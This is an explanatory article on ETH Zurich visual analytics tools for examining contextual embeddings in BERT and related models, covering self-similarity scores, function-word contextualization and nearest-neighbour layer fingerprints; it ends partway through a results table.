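# Mennatallah El-Assady's visual analytics for explaining language model internals

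## What are these tools meant to explain?

Mennatallah El-Assady and Rita Sevastjanova are computer scientists at ETH Zurich. Since 2019 they and their co-authors have built interactive visual tools for examining the insides of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The work belongs to visual analytics, a field that combines computation with interactive graphics so that people can explore data and test hypotheses. The main tools are LMExplorer (2021), LMFingerprints (2022), a workspace for comparing adapted models (2022) and LayerFlow (2025). Sevastjanova is the first author of all four papers, and El-Assady is the last author. Nearly all their findings concern BERT, which Google released in 2018, and other models from 2018 to 2020, all of which are small and old by 2026 standards.

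El-Assady is an assistant professor and heads the university's Interactive Visualization and Intelligence Augmentation (IVIA) Lab, according to the UN's *Panel Members* page. She is also one of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The panel writes annual scientific assessments and has no power to regulate, according to Lennon and Mohamed's *Putting humans at the centre* (2026). Sevastjanova is a postdoctoral researcher in the IVIA Lab and took her doctorate at the University of Konstanz, where both women worked when the group began building these tools.

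### How BERT represents a word

BERT operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000. According to the paper that introduced it, *BERT* (2018), the model starts by adding up three lists of numbers for each token: one for the token itself, one for its position in the text, and one for which of two sentences it belongs to. In BERT-base, the smaller version, each list has 768 numbers, and the sum passes through 12 successive processing steps, called layers. For each token, a layer computes a weighted mix of information from all the tokens in the text, combines it with the token's current numbers, and outputs a new list of 768. This list, called a contextual embedding, represents one token in one particular sentence at one layer.

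BERT's embeddings carry information about the rest of the sentence because of how the model was trained. Its developers picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The model can only predict a hidden token well if the embedding at that position reflects the surrounding words.

Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, use the word "bank" to show how BERT differs from earlier methods. Older techniques such as word2vec and GloVe store a single list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word, so "bank" has the same embedding in "bank account" and "bank of the river". BERT also starts with the same embedding for "bank" in both phrases, apart from the numbers for position. From the first layer on, it adds information from "account" in one phrase and "river" in the other, so the two embeddings become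 different. BERT uses the words on both sides of "bank", whereas a model that works strictly from left to right would represent "bank" in "I accessed the bank account" using only "I accessed the".

To say how far two embeddings have drifted apart, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

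The cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$ is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A token's nearest neighbours are the tokens with the highest cosine similarity to it.

Nobody can look at 768 dimensions, so the tools also use projections, which reduce each embedding to two numbers and draw it as a point. Two common methods are PCA, which keeps the two directions along which the embeddings vary most, and UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours close together. LMExplorer, presented in *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2021), plots words this way so that those with similar embeddings appear near each other. Two coordinates cannot preserve all the distances among points in 768 dimensions, so every such picture distorts some of them.

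### Measuring the influence of context

The group took its central measurement from Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*. The question there was how much a word's embedding depends on the sentence around it, a property called contextualization. Ethayarajh's main score is self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's embeddings in different sentences at one layer:

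$$S_\ell(w)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{1\le a<b\le n}\cos(e_a,e_b)$$

The word $w$ occurs in $n$ sentences, and $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are its embeddings in those sentences at layer $\ell$. The sum includes each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of sentences once.

As an invented example, suppose "bank" appears in two sentences about finance and one about a river. The two financial uses have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and the river use has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them. The self-similarity is the average over the three pairs, (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.7. A layer that ignored context would score 1, and a low score means high contextualization. Three sentences with cosines of 0.7 for every pair would also score 0.7, although no use of the word would stand apart from the others. The average doesn't distinguish these two cases, which is one reason to draw the embeddings as well as score them.

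Whether 0.7 is high depends on how similar the embeddings of unrelated words are. In these models they are surprisingly similar, because embeddings occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a condition called anisotropy. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, Ethayarajh found an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 between randomly chosen words in layers 2 to 8, and of almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh corrects for this by sampling random word occurrences at each layer, computing their average cosine similarity, and subtracting this baseline from the self-similarity. With a baseline of 0.4, "bank" in the example would have an adjusted score of 0.3. With a baseline of 0.7, the adjusted score would be 0, meaning the three uses of "bank" would be no more alike than random words.

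Because self-similarity cannot exceed 1, subtracting the baseline limits the adjusted score to at most 1 minus the baseline. Where the baseline is close to 1, as in GPT-2's last layer, the adjusted score has to be close to 0 regardless of how the model uses context. Ethayarajh's description of that layer as almost maximally context-specific is therefore partly a result of the subtraction. BERT is a less extreme case, but its embeddings also tend to crowd together more in the upper layers.

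Ethayarajh applied the score to BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo, a two-layer model of an older design, using words that occurred in at least five different contexts. In all three models, the adjusted self-similarity fell, on average, from the lower layers to the upper ones. A second score compared each word with the average of all the words in its sentence. In BERT, words from the same sentence mostly became less similar in higher layers but stayed more similar than random words. In GPT-2, they were hardly more similar than random words at any layer. A model can therefore adapt its representation of a word to the sentence without making all the words in the sentence similar.

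Most surprisingly, function words, which have a mainly grammatical role, such as "the" or "of", had among the lowest self-similarity of all words at every layer, although the embeddings of words with many meanings might be expected to vary most. (The five words that Ethayarajh lists, "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to", have the lowest scores in ELMo.) Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts in which a word appears matters more than its number of meanings. In further support, a single fixed direction accounted for less than 5% of the variation in a word's embeddings on average after the correction for anisotropy, which is hard to reconcile with a model that merely picks one of a few stored senses.

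The low scores of function words support the conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Ethayarajh inferred the cause from words that seemed to have few meanings, without measuring how varied each word's contexts were. Sevastjanova and colleagues objected that there are different kinds of function words, some of which carry meaning of their own, and built LMExplorer to examine each kind separately.

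### Rich structure and failed tests

A second reason to look there was that by 2021, two lines of research on models like BERT had reached seemingly opposite answers.

One line of research used probing classifiers. A researcher takes embeddings of words whose grammatical properties are known, trains a small model, often a linear one, to predict those properties, and tests it on new words. If the small model does well, the embeddings must contain the information in some form. Sevastjanova and colleagues list what such probes had found in BERT: word senses, the roles of participants in an event, the nesting of phrases, and links between a pronoun and what it refers to. The probes recovered surface features of words best in the lower layers, syntax in the middle layers, and meaning towards the top.

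The other line of work used adversarial tests, sentences written so that the right answer depends on one difficult feature. In these tests, language models failed on negation, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", modal verbs such as "must", conditionals, conjunctions and simple numerical reasoning. In *WEC-Explainer* (2023), Sevastjanova and El-Assady hid the last word of "All insects have …" and "No insect has …" and collected BERT's ten most likely completions for each. Three words appeared in both lists, and they made no sense in the "no" sentence. Their embeddings were also the least similar to that of "no" among the predictions, which might mean that the negation had little influence on them. *WEC-Explainer* offers this single pair of sentences as a lead for further work.

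Sevastjanova and colleagues see the two lines of research as contradictory, because a model with deep knowledge of syntax should be able to handle the adversarial sentences. The conflict is real but somewhat weaker than they suggest. Some of the adversarial studies they cite are older than BERT. For example, Dasgupta and colleagues' test of sentence embeddings dates from February 2018, eight months before the BERT paper. A successful probe also shows only that a classifier can extract a property from the embeddings. The model may not use that property when it predicts a word, so good probing results and bad test results could both be correct.

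Contextualization scores are another way to study a model's internals, and they need neither an extra classifier nor a task with right answers. They are limited too, because a low self-similarity means that context changes the embedding of "no" a great deal, but the change may not reflect negation.

### The software underneath

Before turning to language models, the group built visual tools in Konstanz for linguists and social scientists, for instance to follow topics through a debate or trace changes in a language over time. Each tool first had to split text into tokens, label parts of speech and find names. El-Assady, Jentner and colleagues (2019) presented *lingvis.io*, a shared framework for these steps, in the system demonstrations track of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

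In lingvis.io, each processing step specifies which other steps it depends on, and each visualization specifies which results it needs. The framework works backwards from these requirements to assemble the chain of steps, then runs it. For example, a view of the topics in a conversation needs a topic model, which needs a list of weighted keywords for each document. Steps may add information to the text but may not alter or delete anything, so one step cannot spoil the input of another. Users set parameters, such as the number of topics, and can in some cases intervene while a step is still running. The paper describes an architecture and reports no trial with users. The framework helped later work because someone designing a new visualization did not have to rebuild the language processing. Sevastjanova and colleagues integrated LMExplorer into it two years later.

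### Who needs an explanation, and for what

In a 2026 interview, iMEdD's *Opening the “black box” with explainable AI*, El-Assady said that any explanation of a model must be faithful, reflecting what happens inside the model, and comprehensible to the people who see it. In her view, machine-learning researchers tend to produce explanations that are faithful but not comprehensible, and researchers who start from the user tend to do the reverse.

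Comprehensible to whom is a question that Sevastjanova and El-Assady had taken up in *WEC-Explainer*, which relates the text that goes into an analysis, the features computed from it, the task and the user. They distinguish three groups of users, with blurred borders. Lay people look at embeddings out of curiosity. Experts in machine learning and language processing want to choose a layer for some application, compare models or improve them. Linguists bring a specific hypothesis and want to know whether the model behaves as their theory predicts. Three earlier projects of the group serve as worked cases:

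| Task | Intended users | Text | What they compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find which properties each layer encodes | Machine-learning and language-processing experts | Sentences that show each word in varied contexts | Scores based on a word's similarity to its neighbours, layer by layer |
| See how well a model separates concepts, such as male and female names | People with general language knowledge | Sentences chosen with word lists | Similarity between groups of words, with and without a sentence around them |
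| Check whether predictions respect function words | Linguists | Sentence pairs that differ in one function word | The ten likeliest words for a gap, and their similarity to the rest of the sentence |

The grouping is based on the authors' judgement and earlier literature, not on a survey of users, and it does not fit perfectly. For example, the framework puts the comparison of concepts in the group with no further purpose, although one of its uses is to check whether a modified model still encodes gender. The paper is more useful for showing how much the choice of text matters. An analyst can use much the same embeddings and similarity scores to answer a linguist's question about "no" or a question about gender bias, depending on which sentences they feed in.

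In 2023, Sevastjanova and El-Assady still did not know exactly how a language model captures context, or whether a property that appears in an early layer remains through the last layer or is replaced by another.

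## What did the 2021 study find about function and content words in BERT?

Sevastjanova and colleagues used LMExplorer to compare several kinds of function and content words in BERT-base, and published the results in 2021 as a long paper in the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Sevastjanova, Hanna Schäfer and El-Assady did the visualization, while Aikaterini-Lida Kalouli and Christin Beck did the computational linguistics. The five authors concluded that BERT handles clear content words and clear function words well but fails on words in between, such as "must", "some" and "yesterday". Their scores show that these words behave differently from "the" and "of", but the claim that BERT fails on them has much weaker support.

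### How LMExplorer draws 12 layers

LMExplorer runs a set of sentences through BERT and collects the embedding of each word at each of the 12 layers. An analyst can show every occurrence of a word as a separate point, or merge the occurrences into one average or median embedding. The tool reduces each layer to a two-dimensional map and stacks the 12 maps from layer 1 at the top to layer 12 at the bottom. Lines join each word's position in one map to its position in the next, and the tool bundles neighbouring lines so that hundreds of them stay readable. Earlier tools typically showed one layer at a time, which made it hard to see a word move from one group of neighbours to another.

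The lines only help if the maps share an orientation. UMAP does not fix the orientation, so one layer's map can be rotated or mirrored relative to the previous one, even if every word has kept its neighbours. To prevent this, the group used Aligned UMAP, which anchors each layer's map to the finished map of the layer before it.

The tool overlays each word's self-similarity score on the maps, using colours from brown for low scores to green for high ones. Words within one standard deviation of a layer's lowest or highest score appear as rectangles instead of circles. The size of each shape also depends on the score, on the same scale in every layer, so analysts can compare layers.

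A plot next to each map shows the distribution of scores in that layer, and selecting a range in the plot highlights the corresponding words in the map. A separate matrix plot has a column for each word and a row for each layer. Clicking on a column finds words with a similar pattern of scores. The search compares the words' 12 scores by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size, so a word that scored 0.8 in every layer would perfectly match one that scored 0.4 in every layer.

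### Where the words ended up

Sevastjanova and colleagues drew 800 sentences at random from RTE-1, RTE-2 and RTE-3, three collections of news sentences that researchers use to test whether one sentence follows from another. They analysed 496 words that occurred more than 5 and fewer than 50 times. Average self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the upper ones, as Ethayarajh had found, and the differences between words grew.

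The researchers looked at the low, high, and near-mean bands of scores in each layer, then followed eight groups of words through the layers. Self-similarity was high throughout for place names such as "Israel" and "Haiti", words with one meaning, such as "attorney" and "tsunami", and words with closely related meanings, such as "universe". "Set", which has several unrelated meanings, was in the low band throughout.

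The function words followed different patterns. "The" and "a" started in the middle band and reached or nearly reached the low band in the upper layers. Prepositions such as "of" and "in" entered the low band after layer 6. Quantifiers such as "some" and "every" stayed in the middle. "Must" and "should" fell from the upper edge of the middle band towards its centre, while "may" rose into the middle from the low band. "Now" and "never" stayed in the middle, and "yesterday" started high and moved towards the middle.

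Ethayarajh's finding therefore describes articles and prepositions better than it describes function words in general. This is the study's most solid result, although the authors name only a handful of words in each group. The choice of corpus may also have affected the results. "Rabies", one of the words with high self-similarity, had to occur at least six times in 800 news sentences to be included. Several of those occurrences may well come from the same few stories, which would make the word's contexts unusually alike.

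### The continuum and its three triggers

The authors explained the pattern using an idea from theoretical linguistics, that content and function words are the two ends of a continuum. "In" is grammatical in that it needs a phrase such as "the house" to attach to, but it also conveys location, so it is less purely functional than "the". Modal verbs, quantifiers and temporal adverbials (expressions of time such as "yesterday") are nearer the middle.

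The authors proposed three possible triggers of contextualization. Variation in sense means a word has several distinct meanings. Modals rate high on this trigger because "must" can express an obligation or a conclusion, and prepositions do because the same one can refer to place or time. Variation in syntactic context means a word fits into many kinds of sentence structure. Variation in semantic context means it occurs in sentences about very different things. The authors rated each group of words on each trigger, used the ratings to predict its contextualization, and compared the predictions with BERT. In the table, high contextualization corresponds to low self-similarity.

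| Word group | Sense variation | Syntactic variation | Semantic variation | Expected contextualization | Contextualization in BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homonyms (unrelated meanings) | high | high | high | high | high |
| Polysemous words (related meanings) | low or high | high | low or high | low or high | low or high |
| Monosemous words (one meaning) | low | high | low | low | low |
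| Temporal adverbials | low | low | high | high | low (mismatch) |
| Modal verbs | high | low | high | high | low (mismatch) |
| Quantifiers | high | low | high | high | low (mismatch) |
| Prepositions | high | low | high | high | high |
| Articles | none | low | high | high | high |

Sevastjanova and colleagues concluded that contextualization depends on a combination of the three triggers and the word's place on the continuum, rather than on multiple meanings or varied contexts alone. They attributed the mismatches to BERT, arguing that it cannot learn the function of modals and quantifiers from context and treats them like words with a single meaning.

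### Does a mismatch mean that BERT fails?

The authors identified the triggers to explain patterns they had already seen, so the five matches are weaker evidence than five successful predictions would have been. In every row of the table, the expected contextualization is the same as the semantic variation, as the authors acknowledge, so the other two triggers add nothing to the predictions. They therefore tested something close to Ethayarajh's explanation that varied contexts produce varied embeddings. The three mismatches could mean that this explanation is incomplete, rather than that BERT has learned these words badly.

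The ratings also cannot explain why BERT contextualizes prepositions more than modals and quantifiers, because all these word classes have the same ratings on all three triggers. The authors suggest that prepositions may be more flexible in their syntax, or closer in meaning to the words they introduce, and leave the question to future work. The first suggestion fits poorly with their own rating of prepositions as low in syntactic variation.

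The high-or-low coding also exaggerates the mismatches. Modals and quantifiers are mostly in the middle band, but the table has only two values, and the authors enter them as low in contextualization, the same as words like "river" in the high self-similarity band. The scores in each layer roughly follow a normal distribution, in which about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If the middle band covers that range, as the paper's description suggests, "must" and "some" are about as contextualized as most words.

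A small change in a word's embedding between sentences might be enough to separate the "must" of obligation from the "must" of inference, so even a large and well-predicted gap would not show that BERT misrepresents a word.

### Word frequency and the missing baseline

It is unclear how "the" got into the analysis. The later paper *LMFingerprints* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2022) used 800 sentences from the same three collections and extracted about 12,000 token embeddings per model. "The" makes up around one word in twenty of English news text, so it should occur several hundred times in a sample of that size, far above the limit of 50. The 2021 paper describes its limits as following Ethayarajh, who set only a minimum.

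The authors may have used only some of the occurrences of very common words, as they explicitly did in *LMFingerprints*, with a cap of 100 embeddings per layer. If they took a random sample in 2021 too, the self-similarity of "the" would be about the same as with all its occurrences, so the missing detail is more of an obstacle to repeating the study than a reason to reject its results.

The paper also mentions no correction for anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings. Ethayarajh's correction subtracts the same number from every word's self-similarity in a layer, so it would not change the order of the words or the three bands. It would affect comparisons between layers, but BERT's embeddings generally crowd together more in higher layers, so a correction would mostly make the overall fall in self-similarity steeper. Trends for individual words are less certain. The paper reports that the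 self-similarity of "field" rises through the layers, and crowding could account for some or all of that rise.

Frequency is a more serious problem, and subtracting a baseline does not remove it. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared the similarity of words' BERT embeddings with estimates of how often the words occur in BERT's training data. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a noun or verb, and experts had labelled whether the shared word has the same meaning in both. More frequent words had lower cosine similarity, even when the meaning was the same. The effect remained after they controlled for the number of dictionary senses. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but a cosine threshold tuned to match human judgements classified only 25%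 that way.

Word frequency offers a simpler explanation for much of the 2021 pattern. "The" and "of" are extremely common and have low self-similarity. "Some", "must" and "now" are less common and fall in the middle, while "tsunami" and "rabies" are rare and score high. Frequency alone does not explain "set" and "field", but Zhou and colleagues found that words with more senses also have lower similarity, which would explain these two.

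This explanation is also unproven. Frequency alone accounted for only about 13% of the variation in similarity among the same-meaning pairs, and that dataset contained no function words. Common words also tend to occur in more varied contexts, so frequency may partly be a proxy for the variety Ethayarajh described. Sevastjanova and colleagues warned that their scores depend on word frequency and called for work on the exact effect. A regression of their 496 scores on frequency and number of senses would show how much variation is left for the continuum to explain.

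### Testing "not", "or" and "all" directly

The linguists' next study, *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (2022), examined models' predictions as well as their embeddings. Kalouli, Sevastjanova, Beck and Maribel Romero wrote it without El-Assady. They had BERT and two similar models from 2019, RoBERTa and ALBERT, fill gaps in sentences whose function words rule out certain answers.

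The first dataset has 1,272 pairs of sentences with conflicting function words, such as "A chair has …" and "A chair has no …". BERT's most likely completion was the same for both sentences in 41% of pairs, compared with 43% for ALBERT and 34% for RoBERTa, averaged over the three types of pair (negation, coordination and quantifiers). A shared completion is not always a mistake. For example, "job" would be a sensible ending for both sentences in the pair "Maria is a mother with a …" and "Maria is a mother without a …".

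The second dataset avoids this problem by listing forbidden answers for each of 2,780 sentences. "A bird flies without …" should not end in "wings". "Mark was born in Athens or in …" should not end in "Greece", because "A or B" sounds wrong when A implies B (Hurford's constraint). The dataset has no sentences with quantifiers because the researchers could not construct any whose wrong answers were logically impossible.

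BERT's first choice was a forbidden word in 41% of cases, RoBERTa's in 32% and ALBERT's in 19%. These figures are averages over three types of sentence, those with "not", "without" and "or". Because 2,470 of the sentences test "or", counting every sentence equally would lower the figures to about 33%, 28% and 8%. Kalouli and colleagues noticed that ALBERT gave much the same completions regardless of the sentence, for example whether a bird or a fly "flies without" something, so its better score does not reflect better understanding.

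These results match the 2021 table poorly. "Without" is a preposition, a group that BERT supposedly handles as expected, but BERT predicted a forbidden word more often after "without" (51%) than in the sentences with "not" (41%) or "or" (32%). Quantifiers are supposedly a weak point, yet BERT repeated its top prediction in only 27% of the quantifier pairs, compared with 46% for negation and 50% for coordination. The types of sentence may differ in difficulty, and "without" is only one preposition. Still, a group's contextualization score seems to be a poor guide to whether BERT's predictions fit the meaning of the group's words.

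Kalouli and colleagues offer a different explanation from the 2021 paper, which blamed embeddings that were not specific enough. They found that a predicted word's embedding had little similarity to the function word's when the prediction was closely related to the sentence's main content word, and more when it was unrelated. They inferred that strong associations between content words lead the model to ignore "not" or "or". Consistent with this, BERT's top prediction was more often a word the sentence ruled out for states such as Texas and California than for Indiana or Minnesota, perhaps because the training data mention Texas and California with their capitals more often. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on examples they inspected in a visual interface, and a low cosine similarity does not prove that the model ignored a word.

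Research on newer models supports the broad division between function and content words. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) studied four models, including ModernBERT and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that generates text. At each layer, they measured how many independent directions the embeddings around a token vary in and how far its neighbours had changed. A simple classifier using only these measurements told function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% when they shuffled the measurements. They counted determiners, pronouns and prepositions as function words and all adverbs as content words, and left out auxiliary verbs, including modals. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether newer models treat "must" or "now" differently from the words at either end of the continuum.

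## How does LMFingerprints compare layers and models, and what did it show?

Self-similarity measures how much a word's embedding changes between sentences, but not what information the embedding takes from each one. LMFingerprints, which Sevastjanova and colleagues presented at the EuroVis visualization conference in 2022, investigates this by examining each token's nearest neighbours. If the embeddings closest to "drive" mostly belong to other verbs, the layer probably encodes part of speech. If they mostly belong to other words in the same sentence, the layer has mixed much of that sentence into "drive". The method works the same way for every model.

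### Scoring a token by its neighbours

LMFingerprints extracts the embedding of every token at every layer, so a word that occurs in five sentences has 60 embeddings in a 12-layer model. For each embedding, it finds the ten most similar ones, excluding other occurrences of the same word. The group also tried using only the three most similar and got comparable results.

The reason for leaving out the same word comes from an earlier article, *Demystifying the Embedding Space of Language Models* (Kehlbeck, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2021), which compared BERT and GPT-2 on sentences containing words with several meanings. In the lower layers of both models, most of a token's nearest neighbours were the same word in other sentences. Listing ten more occurrences of "drive" as neighbours would reveal little about what a layer encodes. But with the same word excluded, an embedding that still sits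 among copies of its own word can get the same neighbour scores as one that has moved far away from them.

Some of the scores measure the degree of contextualization. Besides self-similarity, these include a token's average similarity to the rest of its sentence, the number of different words among its neighbours, and its similarity to its context-0 embedding, which the model produces when it receives the word alone. Other scores describe the type of contextualization by recording what a token has in common with its neighbours:

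- similar meaning, according to the lexical database WordNet, or the same category of name, such as a place
- the same part of speech
- the same part of speech in the word before or after
- similar spelling
- the same position in the sentence
- membership of the same sentence, or of the same three-word sequence

The score for part of speech is the share of neighbours whose tag matches the token's own:

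$$s_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{tag}(n_j)=\text{tag}(t)\right]$$

Here $n_1,\dots,n_k$ are the neighbours of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and each match counts as 1. In an invented example, the neighbours of "drive" in "They drive to work" at layer 4 are seven verbs and three nouns, so the score is 7/10 = 0.7. If "drive" occurs in one other sentence, where nine of its ten neighbours are verbs, that occurrence scores 0.9 and the word's average for the layer is 0.8. The average over all tokens is the layer's score for the whole corpus.

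### From scores to fingerprints

A model's fingerprint is a grid with a column for each score and a row for each layer. The tool ranks the 12 layers on each score and draws a circle for each rank, yellow for high and grey for low. The circles are largest at the two extremes, and white stars mark the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked layers. An analyst can quickly see, for example, that the score for similar spelling peaks near the bottom of a model and the score for shared sentences peaks near the top.

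Ranks hide how much the layers differ. A layer that averages 0.61 when the others average 0.60 would get the same star as one that averages 0.9 when the others average 0.2. Sevastjanova and colleagues point out this limit, and users can click a column to see a line chart of the actual averages.

An analyst can compare groups of words by putting two circular charts side by side, one for each model or score. Words are grouped by part of speech around each circle, and each layer is a coloured line whose distance from the centre shows each word's score. The group chose circles after finding that a matrix took up too much space and a chart with parallel axes became too cluttered. Individual values are hard to compare between two circles, so a straight chart between them shows those values.

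The study ran 800 news sentences through six 12-layer models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, its multilingual version, RoBERTa, GPT-2, XLNet and XLM. Two postdoctoral computational linguists explored the results in informal sessions and described what they noticed. They found the fingerprints simple and effective but needed some time to get used to the circular charts. Sessions like these are good for finding hypotheses, but the paper reports no significance tests and no second corpus, so the patterns the linguists found still need confirmation.

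Finding neighbours is slow, so the group computed them in advance, which limits analysts to a fixed set of sentences. The group expects that larger corpora with more distinct words could cause problems.

### Do the scores agree with probes of BERT?

Before looking for anything new, Sevastjanova and colleagues checked whether their scores for BERT matched what other researchers had found with probing classifiers.

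| Property | Where probes had found it | Where the LMFingerprints score is highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface features | Early layers (sentence length, which words are present) | Early layers (similar spelling) |
| Position in the sentence | Layers 1 to 3 | Layers 1 and 2 |
| Part of speech | Early layers or layers 6 to 8 | Layers 3 and 4 |
| Syntax | Layers 6 to 9 (depth in the sentence's grammatical structure) | Layers 6 to 9 (same part of speech before or after) |
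| Meaning | All layers or upper layers | Early layers, though present in all |

The scores match the cited probes well on position and syntax, especially given that the method involves no training. The match is looser on surface features and meaning. Sentence length and the spelling of neighbours are both surface features, but a layer could encode one without the other. The score for meaning peaks in the early layers, where none of the cited probes had located it. This may be partly because inflected forms such as "run" and "runs" are close in both spelling and meaning.

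Researchers disagree about part of speech mostly because they measured different things. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of BERT-base. Accuracy on a standard collection of tagged text was 90.0% before the first layer, 93.8% at layer 1 and 95.8% at layer 2. It peaked at just under 97% at layer 6 and was still 96.1% at layer 12.

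In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave each classifier one layer plus all the layers below it, then measured how much each additional layer helped. They worked mainly with BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and found that part of speech could be identified from earlier layers than syntax or meaning. Their method finds the layer that brings the biggest improvement, whereas the method of Liu and colleagues finds the layer with the highest accuracy.

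These results are compatible. In the figures from Liu and colleagues, the first two layers account for 5.8 of the 7.0 percentage points of accuracy that BERT-base gains between its input and its best layer. From layer 3 on, accuracy varies by less than one point, so naming a best layer means little. A fingerprint of these accuracies would also show the problem with ranks, because it would put stars on layers 6 and 7 for a lead of a few tenths of a point.

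Sevastjanova and colleagues consider their part-of-speech peak in layers 3 and 4 similar to the result of Tenney and colleagues, but the two methods measure different things. A classifier can find part of speech even if it makes up only a small portion of an embedding, while nearest neighbours depend on the whole embedding. In higher layers, embeddings contain more information about the rest of the sentence, so a verb's nearest neighbours may no longer be verbs, although a classifier could still identify it as one. The group has also described the result inconsistently, as Sevastjanova and El-Assady put part of speech in BERT's middle layers in *WEC-Explainer*.

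Finding information in a layer does not show that BERT uses it there. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports how much BERT's word predictions worsened when a property was removed from one layer at a time. Classifiers could read coarse part-of-speech categories from every layer with over 80% accuracy. Yet removing those categories did the most damage at layer 3 when the input words were hidden, and at layer 11 when they were visible, which neither probing accuracy nor neighbour scores would have predicted.

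### Numbers, and differences between models

One of the clearest new findings is that numbers keep other numbers as neighbours in every layer of BERT, while function words in the upper layers often have neighbours with a different part of speech. The pattern is strongest for years, whose self-similarity also stays high. Sevastjanova and colleagues infer that context does not influence the embeddings of numbers, and they advise caution when using these embeddings to compare words. Some kinds of names, such as place names, also change relatively little.

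A year usually means the same thing in every sentence, so a stable embedding may be appropriate. The corpus could also exaggerate the stability, because its sentences come from pairs that often share a year and much of their wording. If both sentences of a pair are in the sample, the year appears twice in nearly the same context.

BERT and its multilingual version had the most similar fingerprints of the six models. In their early layers, neighbours tend to share spelling and meaning. In the middle layers, they share the category of name and the parts of speech around them, and in the upper layers they come from the same sentence. In RoBERTa, by contrast, words from the same sentence are most similar in the middle layers, and similarity in the surrounding parts of speech is strongest in the upper layers. XLM had the strongest position scores, mainly in its early layers.

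XLNet, whose training was meant to combine GPT-2's word-by-word prediction with BERT's use of context on both sides, is harder to interpret. Unlike in BERT, self-similarity is highest in the upper layers, with the largest jump between layers 7 and 8. Words from the same sentence also become similar to each other in the upper layers. These results conflict by the paper's criteria, because high self-similarity indicates low contextualization, while similarity within sentences indicates high contextualization. Anisotropy could raise both, and the paper describes no correction for it. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) supports the interpretation of low contextualization. It uses a different measure, how strongly a layer concentrates information in individual neurons, and suggests that XLNet's top layer is less specific to context.

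In "New York city", BERT places the embedding of "York" near those of "New" and "city", while GPT-2 places it near those of "Jersey", "Angeles" and "Francisco". Sevastjanova and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2 processing text only from left to right. That explains why GPT-2's embedding of "York" contains no information about "city", which comes after it, but not why it is far from "New", which comes before it. The training objective may matter more. GPT-2 uses the embedding of "York" to predict the next word, and much the same words can follow "New York" and "Los Angeles".

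In GPT-2, the neighbours of nouns also stay similar in meaning through every layer except the last. LMFingerprints therefore suggests using GPT-2's layers 1 to 11, or the early layers of the other models, to compare word meanings. This advice is doubtful because, a year earlier, Kehlbeck and colleagues had found that GPT-2's embeddings lie along a curved surface ordered by position in the sentence. The same word can therefore have distant embeddings if it occurs near the start of one sentence and near the end of another, and a simple search for nearest neighbours would miss such matches. The position score in LMFingerprints may understate this effect, because it counts only exact matches and gives no credit for nearby positions such as 6 and 7.

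### Do function words matter more than they seem to?

In the first layer of BERT, the neighbours of "a" are mainly words with a similar function. By layer 11, many are content words from the same sentence. Other function words also shift this way, and the shift is especially strong for determiners such as "a" and "the". This helps explain the 2021 finding that articles have low self-similarity in the upper layers. If the embedding of "the" reflects the content of its sentence, it will differ between a sentence about an election and one about an earthquake.

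Sevastjanova and colleagues suggest that function words might matter more to classification than people assume, because the upper-layer embedding of "the" also contains information about the meaning of the sentence. This bears on attribution methods, which estimate how much each token contributed to a model's decision, such as whether a review is positive. Some researchers regard an explanation as more or less meaningless if it gives a lot of weight to function words, and Sevastjanova and colleagues suspect that this view goes too far. They say that confirming this would take further experiments, and suggest testing whether highly contextualized tokens also get high attribution scores. Such a test is necessary because a classifier might get the information directly from the nouns instead of from "the".

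Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, studied a related question in newer models, using a different measure of contextualization. They combine one token's embeddings from all layers into a single embedding $e_i$, then train a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score is the reconstruction error:

$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

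A low error means the token retains a lot of the text before it. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners and punctuation had the lowest errors, and nouns had some of the highest. LMFingerprints, by contrast, keeps the layers separate and measures similarity between tokens. In BERT, a token can also reflect words that come after it, which is impossible in the left-to-right models that Razzhigaev and colleagues tested.

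They then deleted such words from the input and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-4o deleted only the punctuation and stopwords (common function words, including articles) that it classified as irrelevant to the meaning.

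| Benchmark | Model | Full text | No articles | No stopwords | GPT-4o deletions |
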